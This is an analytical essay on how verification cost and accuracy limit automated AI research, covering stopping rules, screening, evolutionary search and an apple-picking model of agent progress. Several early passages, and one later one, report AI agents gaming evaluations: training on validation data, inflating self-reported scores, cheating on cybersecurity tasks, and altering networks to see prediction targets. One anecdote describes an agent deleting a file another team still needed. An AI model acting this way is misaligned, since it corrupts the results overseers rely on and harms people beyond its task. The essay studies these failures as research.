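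Bertran and colleagues deliberately provoked this failure by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score above all else. The agents often trained their models on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

A milder version occurs without such instructions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe agents that gamed their self-reported scores. They also found bugs in evaluation code that produced a perfect validation score whatever the data. No legitimate solution can beat a perfect score, so one such bug ended further progress in the search. The effect on selection is the same whether the model exploited a loophole or made a mistake.

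Audits show that many accepted results can be bad. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined the record of each attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so 37% of the passes were false positives. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced its rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

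Current models cheat at very different rates. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case he describes, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

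Even the lowest of these rates matters when good ideas are rare. Suppose again that 1% of ideas are good and the verifier accepts 90% of the good ones, but that it accepts a bad idea only when the agent cheats. If the agent cheats on 0.8% of its bad ideas and is never caught, just over half of the accepted ideas are good. If it cheats on 8%, only about a tenth are.

Best-of-N is even more vulnerable because a single cheating candidate can win. If 0.8% of candidates cheat, a pool of 100 has a 55% chance of containing at least one that does. Research tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these figures only illustrate how the cheating rate would matter.

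### More checks and different checks

A system with plenty of inference compute can use it to check solutions as well as generate them. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem, judge each one up to 50 times, average the judgments, and compare solutions directly when their averages were close. This method solved 8 of 15 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Taking the most common of the 200 answers solved 4, and a single attempt solved 1. On 140 reasoning problems, the three methods solved 97, 75 and 63, respectively. Each result comes from a single run, but checking beat taking the most common answer on all four benchmarks they used.

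On one of the AIME problems, only 1 of the 200 solutions was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong answer. The correct answer received an average verdict of 98% and the popular wrong one 36%, so repeated checking found an answer that voting would have missed. But a different wrong answer received 76%. With 50 verdicts, random variation in that average is only about 6 points, so more verdicts would probably have left it near 76%. Without the one correct solution, the system would have chosen this wrong answer.

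A second check helps much less if it repeats some of the first check's errors, even if those errors are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 ideas, 99 of the 9,900 bad ones might have a fault that the verifier misses every time, such as test data leaking into training. If the verifier's other errors are random and its overall false-positive rate is still 5%, a second check raises the share of accepted ideas that are good to 41%, compared with 77% if all its errors were random. Averaging the verdicts of many checks raises the share to at most about 50%, because the 100 good ideas and the 99 with the fault all pass.

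A further check is therefore more useful if it works differently from the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues found that comparing solutions with each other helped, as did having the model first rewrite them in the style of a formal proof. To check a training idea, a researcher could use a different dataset, a larger model or a fresh implementation, any of which might expose a fault that rerunning the same code would miss.

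Bertran and colleagues tried reproducing the results of the 102 checkpoints from their deliberately provoked runs with fresh implementations. A model summarized the strategy behind each result in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent then had to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data, without the original code or the validation examples. A summary of that length can describe a good training method but is too short to contain the answers to thousands of validation examples.

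The new agent failed to reproduce any of the 38 inflated results, and it also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. The check therefore had a true-positive rate of 91% and let through no bad results, although 38 cases are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several percent. For every result checked, a new agent also had to write the code and train a model again.

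## What a fixed budget buys when checking is expensive

In practice, the budget decides how many candidates a system can consider. If generating an idea costs g, checking it costs c, and the system checks every idea, a budget B pays for

N = B / (g + c)

ideas. Avestimehr and colleagues use this equation in the cost analysis of their NOVA model. A verifier with true-positive rate r then finds about r·M·B/(g + c) new valid results per round, where M is again the chance that a candidate is both valid and new. When a check costs far more than an idea, N is close to B/c, and making ideas cheaper barely changes it.

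### Checking every idea

The table assumes a budget of $10,000 and ideas that cost $0.20 each. Si and colleagues allowed at most 8,192 tokens per idea when they trained a generator by reinforcement learning, and that many tokens cost about $0.20 at $25 per million. Their check, a 25-minute training run on 8 GPUs, costs $8.33 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The table compares it with an automatic test that costs a tenth of a cent and with a training run a thousand times larger. The gains are σ·m(N), the average lead of the best of N ideas when the check is perfect.

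| Price of a check | Ideas checked | Gain | Ideas checked if ideas were free | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | 49,751 | 4.23σ | 10,000,000 | 5.30σ |
| $8.33 | 1,172 | 3.29σ | 1,200 | 3.29σ |
| $8,330 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the cheap test, almost the whole budget is spent on generating ideas, so making ideas free would raise the gain by more than 1σ. With the 25-minute run, the money saved by making ideas free would cover only 28 more candidates and add less than 0.01σ, while halving the price of the run would add about 0.18σ. With the largest run, the budget covers only one idea, so there is nothing to select from.

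When checks are expensive, it is also worthwhile to spend more on generating each idea. At $2 per idea instead of $0.20, the budget would still cover 968 ideas with the 25-minute run, and the smaller pool would lower the gain by less than 0.06σ. Ten times as much thinking per idea would therefore be worth the cost if it improved the average idea by more than this loss.

Checking an idea costs somewhat more than $8.33, because a person or a model first has to turn the idea into code. Si and colleagues had a model write ten versions of each code change in parallel and revise, up to twice, any version that didn't fit the existing code. Although this is inference compute, the system uses it every time it tests an idea, so its cost belongs in c.

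A researcher can also choose how much to spend on each check, for example by repeating runs. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a verifier whose false-positive rate falls as a power of the compute w spent per check:

δ(w) = δ₀ · (w/w₀)^(−a)

Here δ₀ is the rate at a reference amount of compute w₀, and a measures how quickly extra compute removes errors. They then look for the w that minimizes

(g + w) / (r·M − δ(w)·U)

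which is the cost per candidate divided by the rate of new valid results minus the rate of false positives. (U is the chance that a candidate is invalid.) They solve this for checks much cheaper than ideas and find that the best w rises as new valid ideas become rarer.

For checks much more expensive than ideas, g drops out, and setting the derivative to zero gives

w = w₀ · ((1 + a)·δ₀·U / (r·M))^(1/a)

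If a = 1 and new valid ideas become ten times rarer, each check should use about ten times as much compute, and the minimum total compute rises about a hundredfold. One factor of ten comes from the rarity of good ideas and the other from the stricter checks. Avestimehr and colleagues describe their formula as stylized, and the right value of a for training runs is unknown. Repeating a check can reduce false positives from random noise faster than a power law, but not those from errors the repeats share.

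### When to stop testing

A system that tests ideas one at a time does not need to fix N in advance. It can stop when it has found something good enough, and Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when that is. Let X be the value that a test reveals, and let c now be the full cost of generating and testing one more idea, in the same units as X. The stopping point z, which Weitzman calls the reservation price, solves

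c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the expected amount by which one more test would beat a result of z. The searcher should keep testing while the best result so far is below z and stop once it is above.

If the supply of similar candidates is unlimited, z is also the expected net value of the whole search. Let q be the chance that an idea exceeds z. The search then takes 1/q tests on average, at an expected cost of c/q. By the definition of z, the excess over z averages c across all ideas, counting ideas that fall short as zero. Only a fraction q of ideas exceed z, so those ideas exceed it by c/q on average. The search ends with one of them, so its expected value is z + c/q, and subtracting the expected cost leaves z.

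For normally distributed values, with the average idea counted as zero, the rule gives:

| Cost of one test | z | Average number of tests | Average value of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.90σ | 5 | 1.45σ |
| 0.01σ | 1.94σ | 38 | 2.32σ |
| 0.001σ | 2.72σ | 304 | 3.02σ |

To use the table, a researcher has to put a price on improvement. If an improvement of one σ is worth $853, then the $8.53 spent on one idea and its 25-minute run is equivalent to 0.01σ. The researcher should then stop at the first idea that beats the average by 1.94σ, which takes 38 tests and costs $324 on average. A researcher who had to fix the number of tests in advance would do best with about 40 and would net only 1.76σ. The stopping rule does better because it ends lucky searches early and continues unlucky ones for longer.

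When candidates differ, each has its own reservation price z, and the searcher should test the one with the highest z first. This rule can favor a candidate that will probably fail. In an example from Weitzman's paper, a company can develop either of two production processes. The first costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Without the delays and interest that Weitzman includes, developing only the first nets 62.5 on average, and developing only the second nets 28. But their reservation prices are 70 and 140, so the company should try the second first. That order nets 78 on average, and the reverse nets 75.

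If the long shot succeeds, the search ends, and if it fails, the searcher has spent only 20 and can still try the safer process. The severity of a failure doesn't affect z, because the searcher never has to adopt a failed process. A research system should likewise try some ideas that will probably do nothing but could help a great deal.

The rule is harder to apply to a cluster with a fixed budget. Weitzman notes that it doesn't give the best order when the number of tests is limited. If the company could fund only one project, for example, the first process would be the better choice. The rule also assumes that tests happen one after another, that one result gives no information about the other candidates, and that the searcher can't abandon a test halfway. Machine-learning researchers regularly break all three assumptions. A cluster that tests 80 ideas at once can't stop after the 38th,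 and a researcher can end a training run early if it is going badly.

The distribution of a generator's values is also not known in advance. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) adapts the rule to language models by estimating z from the samples drawn so far. The method keeps this estimate optimistic and stops when the best score exceeds it. In tests on two sets of chatbot prompts, it matched the reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer responses. Scoring each response in these tests took little compute, and the method used the reward model's score as the value.

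An imperfect check makes the search less valuable and shorter. If scores correlate with true values at ρ, an idea's expected value given its score has a standard deviation of only ρσ. Applying the rule to these expected values gives a z equal to ρ times the z of a perfect check that costs c/ρ. When each test costs 0.01σ, a perfect check gives a z of 1.94σ and the search takes 38 tests on average. With ρ = 0.70, z falls to 1.26σ and the average to 28 tests. With ρ = 0.36, z is 0.55σ and the average is 16 tests.

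The searcher must also allow for the winner's curse. If the score is the true value plus noise and ρ is 0.70, the searcher should stop when an idea appears to be 2.6σ better than average, although it can be expected to be only 1.26σ better.

### Screening ideas before running them

Being able to generate ideas easily is much more useful when the system does not have to run them all. It can score many ideas with a verifier that needs little compute, such as a language model that reads the proposals, and run only the most promising. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that no general formula can divide a budget between generating and checking in this case, because the best division depends on how well the verifier ranks the ideas.

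If a researcher knows how the score relates to success, the decision about each idea is simple. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a search that ends when one candidate passes an expensive check. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, c the cost of the expensive check, and h the chance, given its score, that a candidate passes. The cheapest policy checks a candidate if h exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise discards it, where τ solves

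c · E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ · g

The expected cost of the whole search is c/τ. This is close to Weitzman's rule, except that the searcher decides whether to run a check instead of whether to accept a result.

For example, suppose a scored idea costs $0.20 and a run costs $8.33. A tenth of the ideas score as promising, and 10% of these succeed, compared with 0.5% of the others. The threshold is then 8.1%, so the system runs only the promising ideas, and each success costs $103 on average. Running every scored idea would cost $588 per success. If scored ideas were free, running only the promising ones would cost $83 per success, the price of ten runs.

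A real system has to learn how scores relate to the chance of passing as it goes. Dughmi and colleagues propose a policy that assumes only that higher scores never mean a lower chance of passing. It works in rounds with growing budgets, adding candidates in each round and checking those with the highest scores. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge, and in practice it did far better than this bound.

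The tests used competition mathematics and programming problems for which the generator had produced at least one correct solution. The best split between generating and checking varied widely from problem to problem. A fixed split that solved all of them needed 2.9 times the adaptive policy's budget in mathematics and 5.5 times its budget in programming.

Research ideas differ in value instead of simply passing or failing, so the normal model is more informative. Suppose a system screens N ideas with a verifier of correlation ρ, runs the k highest scorers, and adopts the one with the best result. An idea's value again has a part that the screen predicts, ρσS, and a part that it misses, σ√(1 − ρ²)·E. Screening raises the first part, while the runs reveal the second. If A is the average score of the k survivors, the gain is approximately

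σ · (ρ·A + √(1 − ρ²)·m(k))

With N = 1,000 and k = 10, A is about 2.65 and m(10) is 1.54. For ρ = 0.70, the formula gives 2.95σ. This is slightly too low because the formula ignores differences in score among the ten survivors. A numerical calculation that includes them gives about 3.0σ. The table adds costs of $0.20 per idea, $0.20 to screen each idea and $8.33 per run.

| Method | Cost | Gain |
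|---|---|---|
| Run 10 ideas without screening | $85 | 1.5σ |
| Screen 1,000 at ρ = 0.36, run 10 | $483 | 2.4σ |
| Screen 1,000 at ρ = 0.70, run 10 | $483 | 3.0σ |
| Run all 1,000 | $8,533 | 3.2σ |

Even the weaker screen achieves about half of the gain from increasing unscreened runs from ten to a thousand. The stronger one achieves nearly all of it, at less than 6% of the cost of doing all thousand runs.

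As Avestimehr and colleagues' remark implies, the best way to split the full $10,000 between ideas and runs depends on how strong the screen is. Under the normal model, the best split at ρ = 0.70 is about 250 runs chosen from nearly 20,000 ideas, which gains about 4.0σ. At ρ = 0.36, it is about 600 runs chosen from 12,500 ideas, which gains about 3.7σ. Neither optimum is sharp, and with the stronger screen, anywhere from 100 to 400 runs gives nearly the same gain. Without a screen, the same budget gains 3.29σ.

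Cheaper inference matters again once the system screens ideas before running them. If ideas and screening both became ten times cheaper, the gain with the ρ = 0.70 screen would rise from about 4.0σ to 4.4σ. If the system instead runs every idea, making ideas free adds less than 0.01σ. Inference compute can therefore replace some experiments, if the screen is as accurate for the ideas it scores highest as it is for ordinary ideas.

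The runs catch some of the screen's errors. If one idea in a thousand has a fault that earns it a top score from the screen, about 20 of the 20,000 ideas will have it and will use up 20 of the 250 runs. Those runs will give poor results, so the system will adopt something else. Best-of-N with the screen alone would almost certainly have adopted one of the faulty ideas.

That protection disappears when the budget covers only one run. After paying $8,330 for the largest run, the system has $1,670 left, enough to generate and screen 4,175 ideas. It can run only the idea that scores highest on the screen, so the run can show whether that idea works but can't help choose among the candidates. The gain is 2.5σ at ρ = 0.70 or 1.3σ at ρ = 0.36.

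These figures are for a run that measures true value perfectly. If the run's results correlate with true value at only 0.8, and the screen gives no information about true value beyond what the run would show, every gain is 0.8 times the stated amount. The 3.0σ gain from screening 1,000 ideas and running ten would become 2.4σ.

### Evaluation in stages

A system can use more than two stages of testing, each requiring more resources than the last. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, improves programs by having language models propose changes and then scoring the results automatically. In its evaluation cascade, users can supply sets of tests in order of difficulty, and a program moves to the next set only if it has done well enough on all the earlier ones (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The system also tries each new program at a small scale first, to remove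 faulty ones before the main tests.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends a first step that takes even less compute. Before running a program, the evaluator checks it for syntax errors and security violations, and stops if it finds any. This check takes almost no compute and should reject few good ideas, since a program that can't be parsed would fail every later test anyway.

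Later stages involve a trade-off because they lower the average cost of a check but can reject good ideas. Suppose a system first gives each idea a one-minute run on the 8 GPUs, which costs $0.33, and then gives the best fifth the full 25-minute run. The average check now costs $2.00 instead of $8.33, and the $10,000 budget covers 4,545 ideas instead of 1,172. If the short run wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ideas, about three times as many good ideas still reach the full run as would without the short run. The advantage disappears if the short run keeps only a quarter of the good ideas, which could happen if good ideas tend to help late in training.

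AlphaEvolve can run long final stages of testing because its proposals are better, so it needs relatively few of them. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small language models, and each check had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, with stronger models and more information in its prompts, needs only thousands of samples and can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate each one. If every check ran to these limits, a million FunSearch checks would take about 333,000 hours of computing, roughly the same as 3,300 AlphaEvolve checks, though the two systems ran on different hardware.

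AlphaEvolve also splits its generation budget between two models. The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash generates most of the candidates, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

### The price of the screen

A screen that reasons about each candidate can itself use a large share of the budget. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this for mathematics and science problems. They had a language model write S solutions per problem and check each solution V times, then chose the solution with the best average verdict. If a check uses λ times as many tokens as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

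C = S · (1 + λV)

For their fine-tuned verifiers, λ was 2. A solution with 32 checks therefore cost as much as 65 solutions without any.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, selection by a verifier needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy. But when Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for checking, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The gap was smaller for the reasoning model QwQ-32B on harder problems, where the verifier needed 4 times as much compute to match voting and 16 times as much to beat it by 2.5%.

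More recently, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) also found that reasoning about correctness used many tokens. A verifier that examined solutions step by step wrote 44,761 tokens per problem on average, while one attempt at a solution took 5,284. With about as many output tokens as the verifier used, a system could draw eight solutions and accept an answer only if all eight agreed. Answers accepted this way were correct in 29 of 35 cases (83%). The verifier's accepted answers were correct in 92 of 105 cases over three runs (88%), a difference small enough to be chance.

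Voting helps little with research proposals, so two other results from Singhi and colleagues are more relevant. First, a model fine-tuned to check solutions reached the same accuracy as an untuned one with up to 16 times less compute. Second, the best number of solutions grew with the compute budget C as C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With a hundred times the budget, a system should therefore generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about 6 times as many checks on each.

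Some verifiers avoid most of this computation by scoring each candidate without writing out any reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* notes that such a verifier needs only one pass through the model per candidate, which leaves more of the budget for generating candidates.

Whether a slower, more accurate screen is worth its price depends on how much each experiment costs. Suppose a system has a $10,000 budget, and raising its screen's correlation from 0.36 to 0.70 increases the price from $0.20 to $2 per idea. If experiments cost $8.33 each, the better screen lowers the best achievable gain from about 3.7σ to 3.6σ, because the system can screen far fewer ideas. If the system instead runs a single $8,330 experiment, the better screen raises the gain from 1.3σ to 2.2σ, even though the system can screen only 759 ideas instead of 4,175.

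## Search in which every idea is run

Screening ideas before testing them saves money only if the screen's scores track how well the ideas work. If they don't, a system can still run every idea. Two experiments with expert reviewers suggest that reading a proposal is a weak check of how well an idea will work, at least when a language model wrote it. The group that conducted these experiments then built a system that automatically ran thousands of such ideas.

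### Ideas as judged and as executed

In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers reviewed anonymous proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human researchers and the rest by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ones and about as good in other respects.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned proposal, 24 from the agent and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about their results. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10.

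| Average score | Agent's ideas, as proposals | Agent's ideas, executed | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The agent's ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

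The proposal scores were also a poor guide to which of the agent's ideas would do best. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17. Using scores with that correlation to choose the best of 100 ideas would gain about 0.4σ, compared with 2.5σ for perfect scores. But with only 24 ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54. So the evidence that reviewers couldn't rank the agent's ideas is much weaker than the evidence that they overrated them.

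Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak baselines, missing analyses and high computing costs. The winner's curse may also have contributed. The agent generated a large pool of ideas and ranked them by how good they looked on paper, while each human submitted one. If the ranking favored the same superficial qualities that impressed the reviewers, the selected proposals would look better than they were.

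### Automating the experiments

Experts spent more than 4,000 hours carrying out those 43 ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si and colleagues replaced the experts with an automated system. Its implementer uses a language model to turn each idea into a change to existing code. A scheduler then determines what hardware the changed code needs and queues the job. A GPU cluster runs the experiment and uploads the results, which the generator can use when it proposes more ideas.

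The system worked on two tasks. The pre-training task used the 25-minute runs described earlier. The researchers adapted this task from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train the same 124-million-parameter model to a target loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. They scored each idea by the reciprocal of the final loss. In the post-training task, the system had to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The score was the highest validation accuracy the model reached within a fixed training time. Ideas could range from new settings to new architectures or algorithms.

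Several times during development, models changed the network in ways that let it see the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues therefore froze the evaluation settings and had the network predict one token at a time in the final test. For post-training, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the system could not read or change.

The quality of the coding affected which ideas got a fair test, because a good idea is wrongly rejected if a coding error makes it crash. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas, 84% of the post-training ideas and 90% of the pre-training ideas ran successfully. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, 42% and 78% did.

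### What the searches found

The search was evolutionary, meaning it built new ideas from earlier successful ones. The first round's ideas were all new. In the second round, the model wrote half of its ideas by varying and combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline (exploitation). For the other half, it received a random sample of earlier ideas and their results and had to propose something completely different (exploration). Later rounds gradually shifted towards exploitation.

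Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each ran one search per task. Each search had ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for pre-training and 50 for post-training.

| Task | Baseline | Best result from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to target loss | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

Sonnet produced the best post-training recipe. It found that a simpler algorithm worked better than GRPO here, then tuned that algorithm's settings. The human result is the best entry from a Stanford class assigned the same problem. Sonnet's 0.6-point lead over the best student means little, because its figure is the highest of 500 validation scores and so probably includes some luck. Its 21-point gain over the baseline is much too large for luck to explain.

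On pre-training, Opus found the best recipe by combining changes to the architecture, better settings and an average of the model's weights over recent checkpoints. The recipe made training 1.8 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 17 times for the human record as of December 2025. Human contestants had been improving on each other's published records for a year and a half. Neither search tested whether its recipe would also help a larger model.

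Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, and its best pre-training idea came in the last round. Sonnet reached 69.4% in the third round of post-training, and none of its remaining 350 ideas scored higher.

Si and colleagues also separated the ideas that only changed existing settings from those that required new code. The table shows the losses on the pre-training task, where the baseline was 3.255 and lower is better.

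| Model | Settings: average | Settings: best | New code: average | New code: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Ideas that needed new code were worse on average, sometimes much worse, but they produced the best result for two models and tied for the best on the third. There were also more of them, which gave them more chances. When a system can run every idea and discard the failures, how much the ideas vary in quality matters as well as their average, so a generator that produces safer ideas can be the worse choice.

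A pre-training search of 800 ideas used up to 2,667 GPU-hours, at 3.3 GPU-hours per idea. That would cost about $6,700 at the price assumed earlier.

### Evolutionary search and best-of-N

To test whether the feedback helped, Si and colleagues compared evolutionary search with best-of-N on the pre-training task, using GPT-5 and up to 240 ideas for each method. The two methods performed about equally well after 80 ideas, but evolutionary search was clearly ahead after 160 and stayed ahead.

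*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the study's two lead authors, compares this with an experiment on reasoning in which making a model think longer about a problem worked better than having another model vote over many separate attempts. In both cases, later work could build on earlier work.

Other researchers have found a much smaller advantage for evolution. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested three evolutionary systems on five programming and mathematics tasks. Each evolved proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, mainly because the model had to read earlier programs first. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution did better than independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons and did no better in one. It did better by 23–28% in the other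 three, all on the same geometry problem, where editing a good solution kept improving it. Before the researchers audited the results, the largest advantage was fivefold, but it came from a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

Tokens are a sensible measure for those tasks because the checks needed little computing power. When every check is a training run, the number of runs matters far more. At the earlier prices of $0.20 to generate an idea and $8.33 to run it, an evolved idea that costs six times as much to generate raises the total cost per idea only from $8.53 to $9.53. Best-of-N could therefore test only 12% more ideas for the same money. The advantage that Si and colleagues measured would probably remain if best-of-N were given those extra ideas.

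Si and colleagues' comparison of the three models is less certain because they ran only one search per model and task. Chance may partly explain why only Opus kept improving. In *Evolution or Illusion* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran each evolutionary system 40 times per task. On one task, the system that did worst in a typical single search produced the best result of any system across all 40.

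It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from selecting good ideas. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two alternatives to evolutionary systems. One was independent sampling. The other showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run successfully, without favoring high scores. Both were competitive, so simply showing the model earlier attempts may provide part of the benefit.

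### Training the generator on the results

Evolutionary search changes the generator's input but not its weights. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the model produces more ideas like those that scored well. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, with each experiment's result as the reward and a reward of zero for failed runs.

Each pre-training batch contained 128 ideas that used eight GPUs each, so running a whole batch at once required 1,024 GPUs. Post-training batches contained 256 ideas that used one GPU each. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 pre-training rounds, and from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 post-training rounds. But the best reward in each batch showed no upward trend on either task. The 68 pre-training rounds would have needed up to 29,000 GPU-hours, about eleven times as many as an evolutionary search.

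The higher average may mostly reflect fewer failed runs. On the pre-training task, the unmodified baseline would earn a reward of 0.307. If every successful run had matched that reward, a rise in the average from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran successfully had risen from 63% to 80%.

A reward of zero for failure favors ideas that are easy to implement. Early in training, ideas that followed the longest reasoning failed more often than those that followed the shortest, and the model's reasoning soon became much shorter. Its ideas also became less varied. In the first pre-training batch, 51 of the 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one type of normalization layer for another or averaging weights over recent checkpoints. In the last batch, 119 did. Testing versions of these two ideas would have taken about 400 of the 427 GPU-hours needed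 for that batch.

This kind of diversity collapse reduces the possible gain from selection. If all the other ideas were distinct, the first batch contained 79 different ideas and the last contained 11. For normally distributed values with the same spread, the best of 79 ideas is 2.4σ above the average, and the best of 11 is 1.6σ above it.

Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies on the post-training task. Showing the model earlier ideas and their results made no clear difference. Rewarding longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. Penalizing similarity to the previous round's ideas kept the ideas varied but did not markedly improve the results.

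Repetition is a problem even without this training. For the 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had their agent generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and all but about 200 per topic were near-duplicates of earlier ones. By the same formula, selecting with a perfect verifier would yield a gain of 2.7σ from 200 distinct ideas, versus 3.6σ from 4,000. Newer models may repeat themselves less. But evolutionary systems can also converge on a narrow range of ideas, and *KernelFoundry* (2026), which describes such a system for writing GPU code, lists this among the known failures of earlier ones.

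### Too few checks or too few good ideas

These results suggest that a shortage of good and varied ideas, rather than the resources needed to check them, may limit automated research. Here the system could run hundreds or thousands of checks, but progress still stalled for two of the three models.

The speedrun is the best evidence that the verifier could have detected much better ideas if the system had proposed and implemented them. Human contestants had found recipes far better than any the searches produced, and a 25-minute run would easily have shown their advantage. The choice of generator also made a large difference. With the same 800 checks, Opus improved the pre-training loss by 0.114 and Sonnet by 0.047.

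But the order reversed on post-training. Sonnet reached 60.4% with just 50 independent ideas, close to the best results from the full 500-idea searches by GPT-5 (60.0%) and Opus (61.6%). One lucky discovery can matter more than hundreds of further ideas, and a different model may make it in each search.

Some ideas may also be missing because their code failed. Si and colleagues report that many promising ideas, especially complicated ones, never ran successfully. With a better programmer, more ideas would have been tested even with the same generator.

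The searches could test so many ideas only because each test was tiny. With runs a thousand times larger, testing 800 ideas would take 2.7 million GPU-hours and cost about $6.7 million. Yang concludes that the main bottleneck is now AI's ability to generate good ideas that generalize beyond narrow benchmarks. Finding out whether an idea generalizes takes more tests, and often larger ones, so a shortage of such ideas is partly a testing problem.

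### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a more general account of why agents stall. Both work at METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, while agents pick quickly but can reach only a share λ, the low ones. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples, then

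share of apples remaining = λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples and the second is the high ones, which agents cannot reduce however much anyone spends on them.

Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as humans do, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1. After one unit of spending, agents alone leave 75% of the apples and humans alone leave 90%. Humans catch up at about five units, and after ten units they leave 37% while agents still leave 60%. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents, who pick five-sixths of the apples they can reach in that time, and the rest on humans.

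In this model, a second agent adds much less than the first because both go after the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied optimization problem as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but that running it twice would not double the gain. A new AI model that can find improvements earlier ones could not gives another burst of progress, which then slows in the same way.

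Much of the evidence shows agents making real but shallow improvements. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model, using one GPU and tests of about five minutes each. It tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to reach a target by about 11%. Some of the helpful changes were just new random seeds, which suggests that luck played a part, although Karpathy reported that the improvements were real and added up.

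AI and human improvements to the speedrun also differed in depth. By April 2026, the record had fallen to 1.4 minutes after 77 improvements, four of which credited AI systems. Two changes from AI systems made the code more efficient, saving about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time. Muon, a new optimizer from human research on the contest's code, saved 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

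The boundary between low and high apples moves as AI models improve. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's open problems, mostly the easiest, and that some six hundred were left. Tao thought the next big advance in AI models might bring a few more within reach. The apple-picking model allows for such jumps but doesn't predict their size.

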